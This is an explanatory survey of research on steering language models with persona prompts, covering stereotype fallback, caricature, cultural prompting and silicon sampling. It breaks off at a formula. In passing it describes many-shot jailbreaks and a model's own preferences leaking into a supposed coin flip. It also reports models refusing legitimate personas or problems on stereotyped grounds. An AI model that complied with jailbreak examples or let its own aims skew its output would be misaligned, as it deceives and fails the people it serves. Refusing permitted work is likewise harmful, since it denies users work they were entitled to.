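# Can prompting reliably steer language models to represent specified perspectives?

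## What steerable pluralism asks of a model, and what a prompt does

Steerable pluralism is a language model's ability to answer in a way that faithfully reflects whatever perspective someone gives it. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A model's default views are the answers it gives to contested questions when nobody specifies a perspective. People often want a different perspective. A teacher may want the case against a policy as its opponents would put it, or a survey designer may want to try a questionnaire on simulated voters before paying for real ones. They usually specify the perspective in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers.

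The term "steerable pluralism" comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), whose paper *Position* is a roadmap for pluralistic alignment, which means building AI systems that serve people with different values. They were concerned about models that training had fitted so closely to one outlook that nobody could steer them to another. Such models are of little use to people who don't share that outlook, and they cited evidence that many models leaned male, White, American, liberal and wealthy. They wrote that models might have some ability to be steered through prompting, but that it "needs to be further evaluated". Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still list steerability with helpfulness and safety among the things developers should check, in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey from Stanford University.

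### What the definition covers

Sorensen and colleagues define steerable pluralism using a query *x* and an attribute *a*, which can be a value, a school of thought, a group of people or some other perspective that an answer might reflect. *M*(*x*, *a*) is the answer that model *M* gives to *x* when *a* is part of its input, and it is faithful if it "is consistent with, or follows from" *a*. A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes *A* if it answers faithfully for the members of *A*. The property is always relative to a list of perspectives, which matters when developers exclude some of them.

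Suppose the query is whether the United States should raise military spending, and the attribute is "a liberal". Either answer is consistent with being a liberal, though no is more typical. If the attribute is instead "a liberal who thinks military spending should rise", only yes is faithful, however typical no may be of liberals. In a longer answer, the reasons should also be ones that a liberal could give. Defending a threatened democracy would be such a reason, but a yes that expressed contempt for welfare programmes would fit the view on military spending without fitting "liberal". The definition covers this case because *a* may be a set of attributes, and Sorensen and colleagues do not require that those attributes usually occur together. Incongruous personas, whose traits seldom occur together in survey data, are therefore ordinary cases under the definition.

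"Follows from" is a much stricter test than "consistent with." A vague answer is consistent with almost any perspective, but few political labels strictly entail an answer to any question. Sorensen and colleagues accept that the standard will vary. A particular ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a moral dilemma, whereas members of a population can disagree. They propose a faithfulness score for each attribute, which could come from human annotators or a second model tuned to judge that attribute, but they don't specify a passing score.

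That leaves "reliably" to be defined. One faithful answer shows only that one prompt worked once. People who rely on prompting need faithful answers for unpopular and unusual perspectives as well as familiar ones. They also need the answers to stay faithful when the prompt or question is reworded, when the conversation is long, and when the model changes. A high average can hide a failure on any of these. For example, a model might represent a mainstream conservative for fifty turns but fail on the first turn to represent a conservative who favours gun control.

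The roadmap defines two other kinds of pluralism, and evaluators can easily score a prompt for one kind as if it were a prompt for another. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a public finds acceptable. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does. If a model were asked about military spending from the hawkish liberal's point of view and returned a balanced survey of the debate, it would do well at Overton pluralism but fail at steerable pluralism.

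Sorensen and colleagues also identify two problems with steerable pluralism. First, someone must decide which attributes a model may take on. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that hate speech might be ruled out, but concede that such choices can be subjective or arbitrary. Second, using broad attributes risks stereotyping people or "flattening" them, which means portraying members of a group as more alike than they are. A more detailed description should reduce that risk, but only if the model's answers follow the details.

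### What training leaves for a prompt to work on

Developers make a chatbot's model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they adjust the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of human writing. The resulting base model amounts to a conditional probability distribution, *P*(*w*ₙ₊₁ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ), which assigns a probability to every possible next piece given the text so far. To generate text, the software draws one piece from the distribution, appends it and repeats. Because a base model continues documents, it will write a helpful assistant's replies if the document looks like the transcript of a conversation with one. Developers of early systems used this by pasting sample conversations in at the top.

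Post-training turns a base model into a dependable assistant. Developers supply dialogues and adjust the model toward the replies they prefer, often using ratings from people. Sorensen and colleagues suspected that this makes a model's answers less representative of the range people give. They compared base and post-trained versions of several models on international survey questions, measuring the distance between the spread of each model's answers and that of real respondents (zero means the two are identical). On these questions, every post-trained version was further from the human answers than its base. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japanese respondents and from 0.36 to 0.52 for American respondents. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the result concerns the spread of answers across a population, so a model could lose that spread and still take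 up a single stated view on request.

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a described person or member of a group, for example, "You are a retired nurse from Ohio who votes Republican and supports abortion rights." A base model processes this prompt as the opening of a document and is likely to continue it in the nurse's voice, while a post-trained model processes it as an instruction within a conversation in which it already has the role of assistant.

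### Simulators, role-play and the Assistant

In 2022 some writers on AI began to describe base models as simulators. To predict what people write, a model must learn patterns in how different people think and argue, and the same network can then continue a pacifist's speech or a general's. The model is roughly like the laws of physics, and the characters are like the objects that obey them. The laws stay the same, and the prompt supplies the starting conditions that determine what happens. If this is right, steering should work for any viewpoint that the training text covers well, and no view of the model's own should interfere.

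On the simulator view, a model should be able to represent unusual personas, because a good predictor uses everything in its context. If the prompt describes a liberal who favours higher military spending, and the model is asked whether this person favours it, the model should put nearly all its probability on yes. It should fall back on what is typical of liberals only for matters the prompt leaves open. A model that gives the typical liberal answer on military spending is therefore predicting badly, or something other than prediction is shaping its answer. However, the model predicts text, and some of the text that introduces a speaker as a typical conservative may well be parody by people who aren't conservative, so a plausible continuation can still misrepresent conservatives.

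Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) build on the simulator idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They argue that a chatbot role-plays the character its prompt describes, but more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a script. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a model asked to think of an object gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without settling on an object, so the object may change if the player asks for the reveal a second time. Similarly, the model's output at any moment is compatible with many characters, and each new line of dialogue rules some out. They say they are describing behaviour and take no position on whether such characters exist as distinct things inside the network.

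A persona prompt of two or three sentences fits many different people. If the role-play account is right, answers should therefore vary from one run to the next on anything the prompt doesn't specify, even while each run stays coherent. The account also gives a reason to expect trouble in long conversations, because the dialogue keeps growing after the brief opening description and, as Shanahan and colleagues put it, the original characterisation "will be extended and/or overwritten". A user can cause this unintentionally. However, their analysis deals mainly with base models, which they hold have no authentic voice beneath their roles. The third account depends on whether post-training installs something like one.

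*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, argues that post-training refines one character in particular, which it calls the Assistant. In the paper's formal account, pre-training gives the model a distribution over possible personas, and each post-training example is evidence about which persona the model should adopt. Rewarding reply *y* to input *x* shifts weight toward personas that would give that reply. Post-training still leaves a distribution, which the prompt narrows further. The paper uses this to explain many-shot jailbreaks, in which an attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. On this account, the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

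Marks and colleagues cite work that found directions in a model's internal activity corresponding to traits such as sycophancy. Both training data and system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation, shifted the model along these directions. If prompts and training act on the same directions, a persona prompt changes the model's behaviour and not just its vocabulary, though its effect may still be weak compared with that of post-training.

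On this account, a user who writes a persona prompt is asking the Assistant to play someone else. *The Persona Selection Model* distinguishes faithful actors, who set their own aims aside while in character, from unfaithful ones, like an actor playing Hamlet who has the prince argue for higher actors' pay. The paper applies this distinction to a hypothetical persona behind the Assistant, but it applies equally well to the Assistant playing a hawkish liberal. The paper also reports an experiment suggesting that the Assistant's traits can affect text outside its own turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a message, written in the user's voice, saying that a coin flip would decide between a task the model favours and one it disfavours. The model then completed the sentence giving the result. In one version, it continued with "heads", the favoured task, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the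 time. The pattern held across 50 variants, while the base model behind Sonnet 4.5 typically stayed near even odds.

*The Persona Selection Model* offers "persona leakage" as one explanation, in which the Assistant's traits become more likely to appear in everything the model writes, perhaps including every other persona. The paper also offers rival explanations, and the experiment involved no political persona. But if leakage is real, default views should appear in prompted ones, most visibly where the requested view is furthest from the Assistant's character. The simulator view gives no reason to expect that pattern, so looking for it is the clearest way to test the accounts against each other. One test would be to give a base model and its post-trained version the same description, in a form each can use. If only the post-trained version reverts towards the defaults, post-training is the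 likely cause. If both miss the same personas, the weakness probably lies in what the model learned in pre-training. A mixed result is quite possible, since the paper allows that a model may simulate a character badly.

### Declining a viewpoint and failing at it

A model may also fail to argue for a position because its developer does not want it to. OpenAI sets out the intended behaviour of the models behind its products in the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls a formal framework for that behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists the levels of authority its rules can have, in order, as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. Root-level rules are the only ones that can never be overridden.

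*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the headings of an earlier version of the spec, including two user-level rules about perspective. The model should assume an objective point of view, and it should "present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Together, these rules make neutrality the default and allow advocacy on request. The list also bars targeted manipulation of political views, contributions to extremist agendas that promote violence, and hateful content directed at protected groups. An essay in the voice of the hawkish liberal is well within these limits. Messages designed to play on the fears of one bloc of voters would probably violate them, even if they argued for the same increase in spending, because the ban on manipulation concerns the text's purpose.

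OpenAI has since revised the document. The notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to the rule on perspectives, though both refer to minor edits without listing them. Two announced changes could affect persona prompts in a few cases. The December update has the model refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play with teenagers. The August update clarifies how the model should handle false or unsupported premises, which may matter for a persona whose outlook rests on a factual error.

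Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for Claude. Marks and colleagues describe it as partly an attempt to create a new archetype of what an AI assistant can be, which post-training then elicits. If they are right, the constitution affects how Claude responds to every persona prompt, even where it has no rule about them, because it helps form Claude's underlying character.

Exclusions of this kind remove attributes from the set *A*. A model that declines to write propaganda for a violent movement has not failed at steerable pluralism with respect to the perspectives its developer allows, and the refusal is no evidence about whether it could have written the text. Refusing to represent the hawkish liberal would be a failure, because the model would be treating an allowed perspective as forbidden. A model that is unable to represent that perspective instead accepts the role and then gives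 somebody else's opinion.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a model can't represent a perspective or has been trained not to express it fully. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had changed its refusal style to "safe completion", meant to make replies near a safety boundary more helpful and transparent, so a hedged or partial answer may result from this policy. *The Persona Selection Model* gives a hypothetical example in which the output alone doesn't reveal the cause. Developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a well-informed character who lies or, for that topic only, a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. It would give the same denial in both cases. A weak defence of a position is ambiguous in the same way. One remedy is to also have the model predict which survey answer a holder of the position would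 choose. Accurate predictions alongside weak advocacy suggest that the model has the knowledge but training limits its expression.

Written permission doesn't guarantee that a model will perform the task either. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that the company's models followed the document significantly better than its best system from the previous May, but still had significant room to improve. How a study counts refusals therefore affects what it can show. Scoring them as wrong answers may understate what a model can do, while discarding them overstates how often a user who asks for a perspective will get it.

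## Steering a model to one person's stated views

A model that accepts a persona can still express opinions that the persona does not hold, especially when the persona disagrees with its own group. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, analysed a Pew Research Center survey and found that 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. A prompt describing such a person names a group and a stance that suggest different answers. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition of steerable pluralism, the model should follow the stance.

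### Incongruous personas

Liu and colleagues gave each persona one demographic trait and one stance, such as a liberal who thinks the American military should be much larger. The paired traits were liberal and conservative, Black and White, and female and male. For each pair, they used OpinionQA, a dataset of Pew survey responses, to choose twenty stances on which the two groups differ sharply. A persona is congruous if survey respondents in its group are more likely than other respondents to hold its stance, and incongruous if they are less likely. They dropped any stance that under 5% of a group held, so the incongruous personas are uncommon but not extremely rare.

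The study covered seven models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, and four versions of Tülu 2, which other developers built from the same Llama 2 base. For each persona, each model had to write 50 statements that the person would agree with and others would not, for a total of 105,000. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement was more likely to support the persona's stance or the opposite one. The steerability score is the percentage of statements judged to support the persona's stance.

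Paid annotators labelled 1,200 of the statements to check GPT-4's labels. GPT-4's labels agreed with theirs at an F1 score of 96.3%, a measure that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The sample left out ambiguous statements and everything from two of the Tülu models, whose output was sometimes off the point, so agreement across the full set was probably somewhat lower.

The table gives the average scores of the seven models, in per cent. "Stance only" refers to personas with no demographic trait.

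| Topic | Stance only | Congruous | Incongruous | Congruous minus incongruous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 | 16.6 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 | 7.9 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 | 4.7 |

The paper's headline figure is the average of the three gaps, 9.7 percentage points. All seven models did worse on incongruous political personas than on congruous ones. The smallest supervised-only Tülu model had the largest drop, from 90.0 for congruous personas to 63.8 for incongruous ones, and even GPT-3.5 dropped from 100.0 to 83.5. But GPT-3.5 did about as well on incongruous gender and race personas as on congruous ones. On gender, it scored 98.0 for congruous personas and 98.6 for incongruous ones, and on race its gap was just over one point.

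### Stereotypes and default views

The models could argue for these stances. GPT-3.5 supported a political stance every time when the prompt named no group. It lost 16.5 points only when the prompt attached the stance to the political group less likely to hold it. Liu and colleagues suggest that models overgeneralise from the demographic label. This is stereotype fallback, in which a model gives the view typical of the persona's group instead of the one the prompt specified.

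Two further results fit that explanation. The gap was statistically significant in 101 of the 140 combinations of model and political stance. It was also larger for stances on which the human groups disagreed more, as one would expect if stronger stereotypes are harder to override. This disagreement accounted for about a third of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.325).

The result does not reflect drift toward the models' default views, which Liu and colleagues measured by putting the original Pew questions to each model as multiple choice. The models were more steerable toward the side they had chosen by default in only 51.5% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance, and their default answers explained under 2% of the variation in steerability (R² = 0.018). For example, if a model that favours a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants plays a conservative who also favours it,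 falling back on the stereotype would make the model argue for tougher enforcement, which moves it away from its own default.

Multiple choice is a rough way to measure defaults, since models often answer the same question differently in open-ended text. Post-training also seems to have made some stances easier to elicit than others. When the prompt gave only the stance that legal same-sex marriage is very good for society, 87.0% of statements from the Llama 2 chat models, which Meta trained with human feedback, supported it, compared with 71.6% from the Tülu models that had only learned from example dialogues. When the stance was that it is very bad for society, the figure was 76.8% for both groups. The two families learned from different data, so the training method may not be the whole cause. Still, a model's training can favour one side of an issue even where its defaults don't explain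 the congruity gap.

These findings don't fit well with the accounts of persona prompts in the previous section. Persona leakage, in which the Assistant's traits show up in its characters, would move answers toward the defaults, but Liu and colleagues found little sign of that. A good simulator, on the other hand, should give a stated view far more weight than a group average. All seven models had been post-trained, so the experiment can't show which stage of training produced the fallback.

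Defaults may matter more for details the prompt leaves out. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) reports that models tend toward a default persona when a value is unspecified, and that this default differs between models. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave twelve recent models three facts about a user and asked for personalised writing, such as a dating profile. On average, 31.1% of the models' claims about the user were invented, and another 10.5% were stereotypes. The experiment concerns unstated facts about a user's life, so it doesn't show how these models treat a political view stated in the prompt.

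### What newer models add

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Liu's design on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026), but its accuracy scores measure how well small open models predict survey answers. It is therefore unknown whether the political gap of 16.6 points has shrunk in current frontier models.

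In *NepPlural*, Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026) tested three frontier models (Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna) on a related task. They wrote six Nepali personas, each with four target attributes: a stance on young people leaving to work abroad, a main reason for it, a value orientation (toward self, family or nation) and an emotional tone. Each model answered six questions as each persona, in the style of a YouTube comment. Three native speakers then labelled the 108 answers without knowing which model or persona each came from.

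The majority label matched the target in 59.3% of answers for stance, 75.0% for reason, 69.4% for value orientation and 76.9% for tone, but all four matched in only 33.3%. Nyachhyon and colleagues conclude that models can adopt single attributes but struggle to maintain several at once.

The numbers give less support to that conclusion than they seem to. If errors on the four attributes were independent, all four would match in 0.593 × 0.750 × 0.694 × 0.769, or about 24%, of answers. The models did somewhat better than that, so their errors tended to fall in the same answers. Ordinary errors on each attribute are enough to explain the low share of answers that matched all four. Because every prompt described a full persona, the study can't show whether a model would have done better on an attribute if the prompt had specified only that one.

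Some of the mismatches may not be due to the models. The same native speakers agreed only moderately when they labelled real comments, with a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One persona "prizes personal freedom and peace of mind above all", yet its target reason for migration is economic necessity. A faithful answer could easily miss that target, and this persona had the lowest score of the six, with all four attributes matching in 16.7% of answers. The study had no comments written by people from the same descriptions for comparison, so it is hard to know how high a score to expect.

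Nyachhyon and colleagues also looked for a "congruence gap" and found none, with a score of 33.3% on all four attributes for both groups of personas. This doesn't overturn Liu and colleagues' result, because the two studies define "congruent" differently. Nyachhyon and colleagues use it for personas close to the individualist outlook that other researchers attribute to Western-leaning models, so their comparison tests for default views. Liu and colleagues use it for personas whose own traits usually go together. An angry Nepali patriot who wants young people to stay is incongruent in the first sense but congruent in the second.

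The result is also imprecise. With 54 answers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −18.5 to +18.5 points, wide enough to include a gap as large as Liu's 16.6 points for politics. Results also varied by model. GPT 5.6 Luna did 16.7 points better on the Western-style personas and Gemini 3.6 Flash did 22.2 points worse, each with 18 answers per group.

### Flattening and misportrayal

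A model can give the right stance and still caricature the person. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature as a portrayal that scores high on two measures, individuation and exaggeration. Individuation is how well a classifier can tell a persona's text from text on the same topic with no demographic specified. Exaggeration is how far the text leans toward features associated with the group and away from the topic. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 was especially prone to caricature when it portrayed political and marginalised groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial.

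Cheng and colleagues recommended richer descriptions as a remedy for exaggeration, and Liu and colleagues' incongruous personas partly test this. Exaggeration averaged 0.146 for congruous personas and 0.114 for incongruous ones. But Liu and colleagues computed these averages only over statements that supported the requested stance, which excluded those in which a model had fallen back on the stereotype. The improvement therefore applies only when the model follows the description.

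In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue more generally against substituting models for people. Online text seldom records who wrote it, so much of what a model learns to associate with an identity may come from outsiders writing about the group. A model prompted as a blind person may therefore sound like a sighted person's idea of one. Training also rewards likely text, which pushes out the less common views within a group. Wang and colleagues tested four models against 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities and found evidence of both problems. They also object to substitution on ethical grounds, because it repeats a history of others speaking for marginalised groups.

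The models in Liu's study that were easiest to steer also produced the least varied statements. Average steerability toward a stance was 81.1% for the Llama-based models that had learned only from example dialogues and 90.3% for those trained with human feedback. Liu and colleagues measured variety by converting each statement into a numerical representation of its meaning and averaging the distances between statements for the same persona. GPT-3.5, the most steerable model, scored 0.186, compared with 0.415 for the large Llama 2 chat model and 0.535 for the large Tülu model without preference training. This may not matter to a user who wants one argument from a hawkish liberal, but a user who wants to know the different reasons such people have will get a narrow selection.

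More recent work finds a similar trade-off. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and had the models take a standard personality test as those personas. They measured fidelity as the rank correlation between the assigned trait levels and the answers, with a maximum of 1. Every model that scored above 0.9 separated its high-trait and low-trait personas by more than six standard deviations, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B separated them by 13.7.

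Xiao and colleagues compare these figures with differences between human groups, which are usually under half a standard deviation. The comparison is uneven because they grouped the personas by the trait being tested, while studies of people usually compare groups such as men and women. Still, personas assigned the same level of extraversion varied little. Answers run from 1 to 5, so a separation of 13.7 means that their scores typically had a standard deviation below 0.3 points.

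When the models wrote free-text introductions for the personas, 89% of the introductions stated the persona's gender but only 23% stated its social class. These figures come from a keyword search, which would have missed class conveyed through a job or a neighbourhood. One model, HER-32B, refused to play a neurotic, disagreeable accountant with no education, describing the profile as contradictory. The lack of education is hard to reconcile with the job, but the personality traits are not. Most of the eight models were small, and none was a general-purpose frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

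### Biases that a persona brings out

Assigning a persona can also change how well a model performs on tasks unrelated to opinion. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) had four models solve problems from 24 reasoning datasets while playing 19 personas, such as a physically disabled person or a religious person. The correct answers don't depend on who is answering, so playing a persona faithfully is no reason for accuracy to change with the persona's race, religion or disability.

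When GPT-3.5 was assigned personas, 80% of them showed bias, and accuracy on some datasets fell by more than 70%. The model sometimes declined a problem on the grounds that such a person lacked the mathematical knowledge. Yet the same models rejected the stereotype that Black people are worse at mathematics when asked about it directly. GPT-4 Turbo did best of the four models but still showed bias for 42% of the personas.

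Asking a model directly about stereotypes is thus a poor test of how it will portray someone. The experiment also shows that a demographic label can affect answers to questions on which the prompt gives the persona no view. The models tested are now old, and the closest recent study measures something different. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) measured how unstable four open models' multiple-choice answers were under 41 personas, some of them drawn from Gupta and colleagues. Larger models were more stable, but a stable model could still be biased.

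### Changing how the prompt introduces the persona

Some of the stereotyping depends on the wording of the prompt. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine kinds of persona prompt on five open models, combining three formats with three ways of signalling identity. The formats were direct address ("You are a Hispanic woman"), an instruction to think of such a person, and a short interview in which the persona had already answered questions about their identity. The identity signals were a plain description, labelled categories such as race and gender, and a title and surname such as "Ms. Hernandez".

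The models wrote self-descriptions and social media biographies for 15 combinations of race and gender. Lutz and colleagues counted "marked words", which appear significantly more often for a group than for a White or male reference group. "Resilience" and "strength" were typical for Black personas, and "heritage" for most non-White groups. Prompts using surnames and interviews produced the fewest marked words in self-descriptions across all five models.

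In an extreme case, the prompt's format changed the language a model answered in. When English prompts asked OLMo-2-32B to think of a person and described that person as Hispanic, 98.8% of its self-descriptions were in a language other than English. When the same description came as an interview, none were.

The benefit for opinions was smaller. Lutz and colleagues also asked the models 100 Pew questions and measured the distance between their answers and those of the real group. For the best model, OLMo-2-7B, the distance was 0.12 with an interview that stated the identity and 0.14 with every other prompt. Random answers would give 0.25. Surnames made no difference to this measure, even in an interview.

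A model that ignored the persona would also produce very few marked words, so a fall in their number doesn't prove that the portrait is better either. Lutz and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that race and gender alone shouldn't determine how people describe themselves. That is reasonable for a biography, but a surname may reduce stereotyping partly because it is a weaker or misleading cue. Some models took surnames common among Black Americans to be French, and one described Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris.

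None of these prompts gave the persona a political stance, so the study doesn't show whether a different format would prevent the fallback that Liu and colleagues found. A surname can't convey that someone is a liberal who wants a larger military, but an interview could, by having the persona answer a question about defence spending before the real task begins. This would be easy to test on Liu's sixty stances.

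## Steering a model to the opinions of a group or a country

Members of a group hold different views. When a prompt asks how a Republican or a Russian would answer, researchers can compare the model's output with the group's average answer, the spread of its answers, and the combinations of answers that its members give. Distributional pluralism concerns the spread of answers.

A model can match a group's average opinion without matching the spread of its opinions. On a five-point scale, a group split evenly between 1 and 5 has the same average as a group in which everyone chooses 3. Matching the combinations of opinions that people hold is harder still. Suppose half of a group supports a border wall and opposes a carbon tax, and the other half does the reverse. If a model's simulated respondents answer each question at random, with equal chances of support and opposition, they match the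 group's average and spread on both questions, but about half of them support both policies or oppose both, which nobody in the real group does.

### Groups within the United States

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced OpinionQA, which pairs 1,498 Pew survey questions with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options with the distribution of the group's answers. Their measure accounts for the order of the options, so if people answer "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" scores better than one that answers "not at all".

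To test steering, they prompted the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 of the groups. They tried three kinds of prompt: an earlier survey answer that revealed the group, a short self-description, and an instruction to pretend to be a member. They scored each question with the prompt that worked best, which favours the models, because a user wouldn't know in advance which to choose. The gains were still modest. Most models' answers moved closer to the groups' answers, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the groups that a model had represented poorly were still represented worse than the others.

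By default, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. Santurkar and colleagues found that it reproduced the most common views of liberals and moderates but left out the disagreement within those groups, a form of flattening. Comparing only the most common answers would have made the model look highly representative of Democrats.

### Countries

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, whose default answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

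When a prompt asked how someone from a named country would respond, the model's answers overall became most similar to those of people in that country. This is an early example of cultural prompting, in which a prompt asks a model to answer as a person from a particular culture. Changing only the language of the questions did not have this effect. The model's answers to questions in Russian still resembled American opinion more than Russian opinion.

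Some errors were large despite the overall improvement. One question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, while about 31% of Russians chose it. The Russia prompt raised that probability to 73.9%, so the error on that option grew from about 30 points to 43. With the same prompt, the model gave "morally acceptable" only 0.5%, although it was the most common answer among Russians, at 42.1%. The model's written explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model may have had little training data about particular countries and learned superficial associations from it.

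A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, also has trouble representing Singaporeans' opinions. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) tested silicon sampling, which replaces human survey respondents with a model prompted with many personas. They gave GPT-5.4 descriptions of 2,012 Singaporeans who had taken the World Values Survey, covering 14 characteristics such as age, religion, ethnicity and job. The model answered 27 questions about immigration and ethics 30 times as each person.

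The personas' average answers differed from the real averages by about 0.4 standard deviations. Lam and colleagues call this moderately faithful, but some of the errors were large. For example, respondents rated their agreement that immigration gives asylum to persecuted people from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree). Real Singaporeans averaged 0.52, while the personas averaged 1.76 when the model answered the survey in small blocks and 1.30 when it answered everything at once.

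The personas reproduced the spread of answers less well. On seven of the 19 ethical questions, including one about benefit fraud, they averaged 1.00 on a scale that starts at 1, "never justifiable", so practically every persona must have given that answer. Real respondents averaged 2.51 on benefit fraud. The personas were more accepting of divorce, however, averaging above 6 where real respondents averaged 4.14. The study doesn't compare the personas with GPT-5.4 answering without a description, so it shows how close they came to Singaporean opinion but not how much the descriptions helped.

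### The dispute over silicon sampling

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced silicon sampling and made the case for it using GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. Internet users don't represent the voting population, so a model trained on their writing will not either. Argyle and colleagues' solution was to take the mix of people from a real survey. If *V* is a vote and *B* a person's background, then

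*P*(*V*) = Σ *P*(*V* | *B*) × *P*(*B*), summed over all backgrounds.

A representative survey supplies *P*(*B*), the distribution of backgrounds in the population, and the model supplies only *P*(*V* | *B*), the probability that a person with a given background votes a certain way. The method works only if the model estimates *P*(*V* | *B*) accurately. Argyle and colleagues call that property algorithmic fidelity and define it as how accurately a model reflects the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in human groups.

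In their first study, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey participants and had it list four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Human judges, asked whether each list came from a person or a computer, attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to people, a difference well within chance. In two further studies, the team reported that GPT-3's answers showed the same relationships between demographics, attitudes and behaviour as the human data. They concluded that researchers studying US politics could "confidently" use silicon samples to explore hypotheses before paying for human subjects.

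Bisbee and colleagues were more sceptical in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). They found that the averages of simulated answers matched people's well, but that the answers varied less. According to *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), they also found that the models did not reproduce the links between people's characteristics and their opinions, that results changed as developers updated the models, and that performance fell when the prompts left out party and ideology.

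Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, point out that the rival studies measured different things. Their own earlier work looked at averages and relationships, Santurkar and colleagues looked at subgroups, and Bisbee and colleagues looked at variation. Success on one of these measures is little evidence of success on the others. Argyle and colleagues also warn that a failure may come from a poor prompt, the choice of model or its post-training rather than from a limit of language models in general. They mainly recommend that researchers validate the model in every study against a standard set in advance.

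This explains much of the disagreement, but it also weakens the case for silicon sampling as a cheap replacement for surveys. If researchers need human answers to check the model, they still have to do some of the surveying.

Shor and colleagues compared models with more than 17,000 Americans on 30 policy questions from a 2021 election survey. Their paper is an unfinished draft, and its abstract counts 18 models while its tables list about 30. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the best at predicting individuals. It was right 72.1% of the time, with about a third fewer errors than always guessing the majority view would produce. GPT-5 mini did only slightly better than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 70.5% against 69.9%. The tests did not include the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

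A model can estimate overall support for a policy fairly accurately while misjudging support within each party. Gemini 3 Flash's median error was 6.7 percentage points for overall support, but 20.0 points for support among Democrats and 33.3 points among Republicans. Errors this large can produce a fairly accurate total only if they partly cancel, as they do when a model portrays each party as more extreme than it is. Every model in the table had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. Shor and colleagues also found that the models relied heavily on party and much less on other characteristics when predicting opinions.

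They argue that performance is worse for rare groups such as Black Republicans, but their evidence is mixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model in that analysis, had an average error of 26.9 points for Black Republicans and 29.5 points for Republicans as a whole, so by that measure it does poorly on Republicans generally. However, it picked the majority side on only half of the issues for Black Republicans, compared with 80% for Republicans as a whole.

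The same model's estimates also varied with the order in which the prompt listed each person's characteristics. Shor and colleagues changed only this order, 100 times for 200 respondents. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates of support ranged from 5.9 points on border patrols to 19.9 points on an abortion question.

### Describing a spread of opinion and sampling from it

Distributional alignment is how closely the spread of a model's answers matches the spread in a real group. One common measure is total variation distance. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the group that chooses option *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the model's share, then

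TV = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|.

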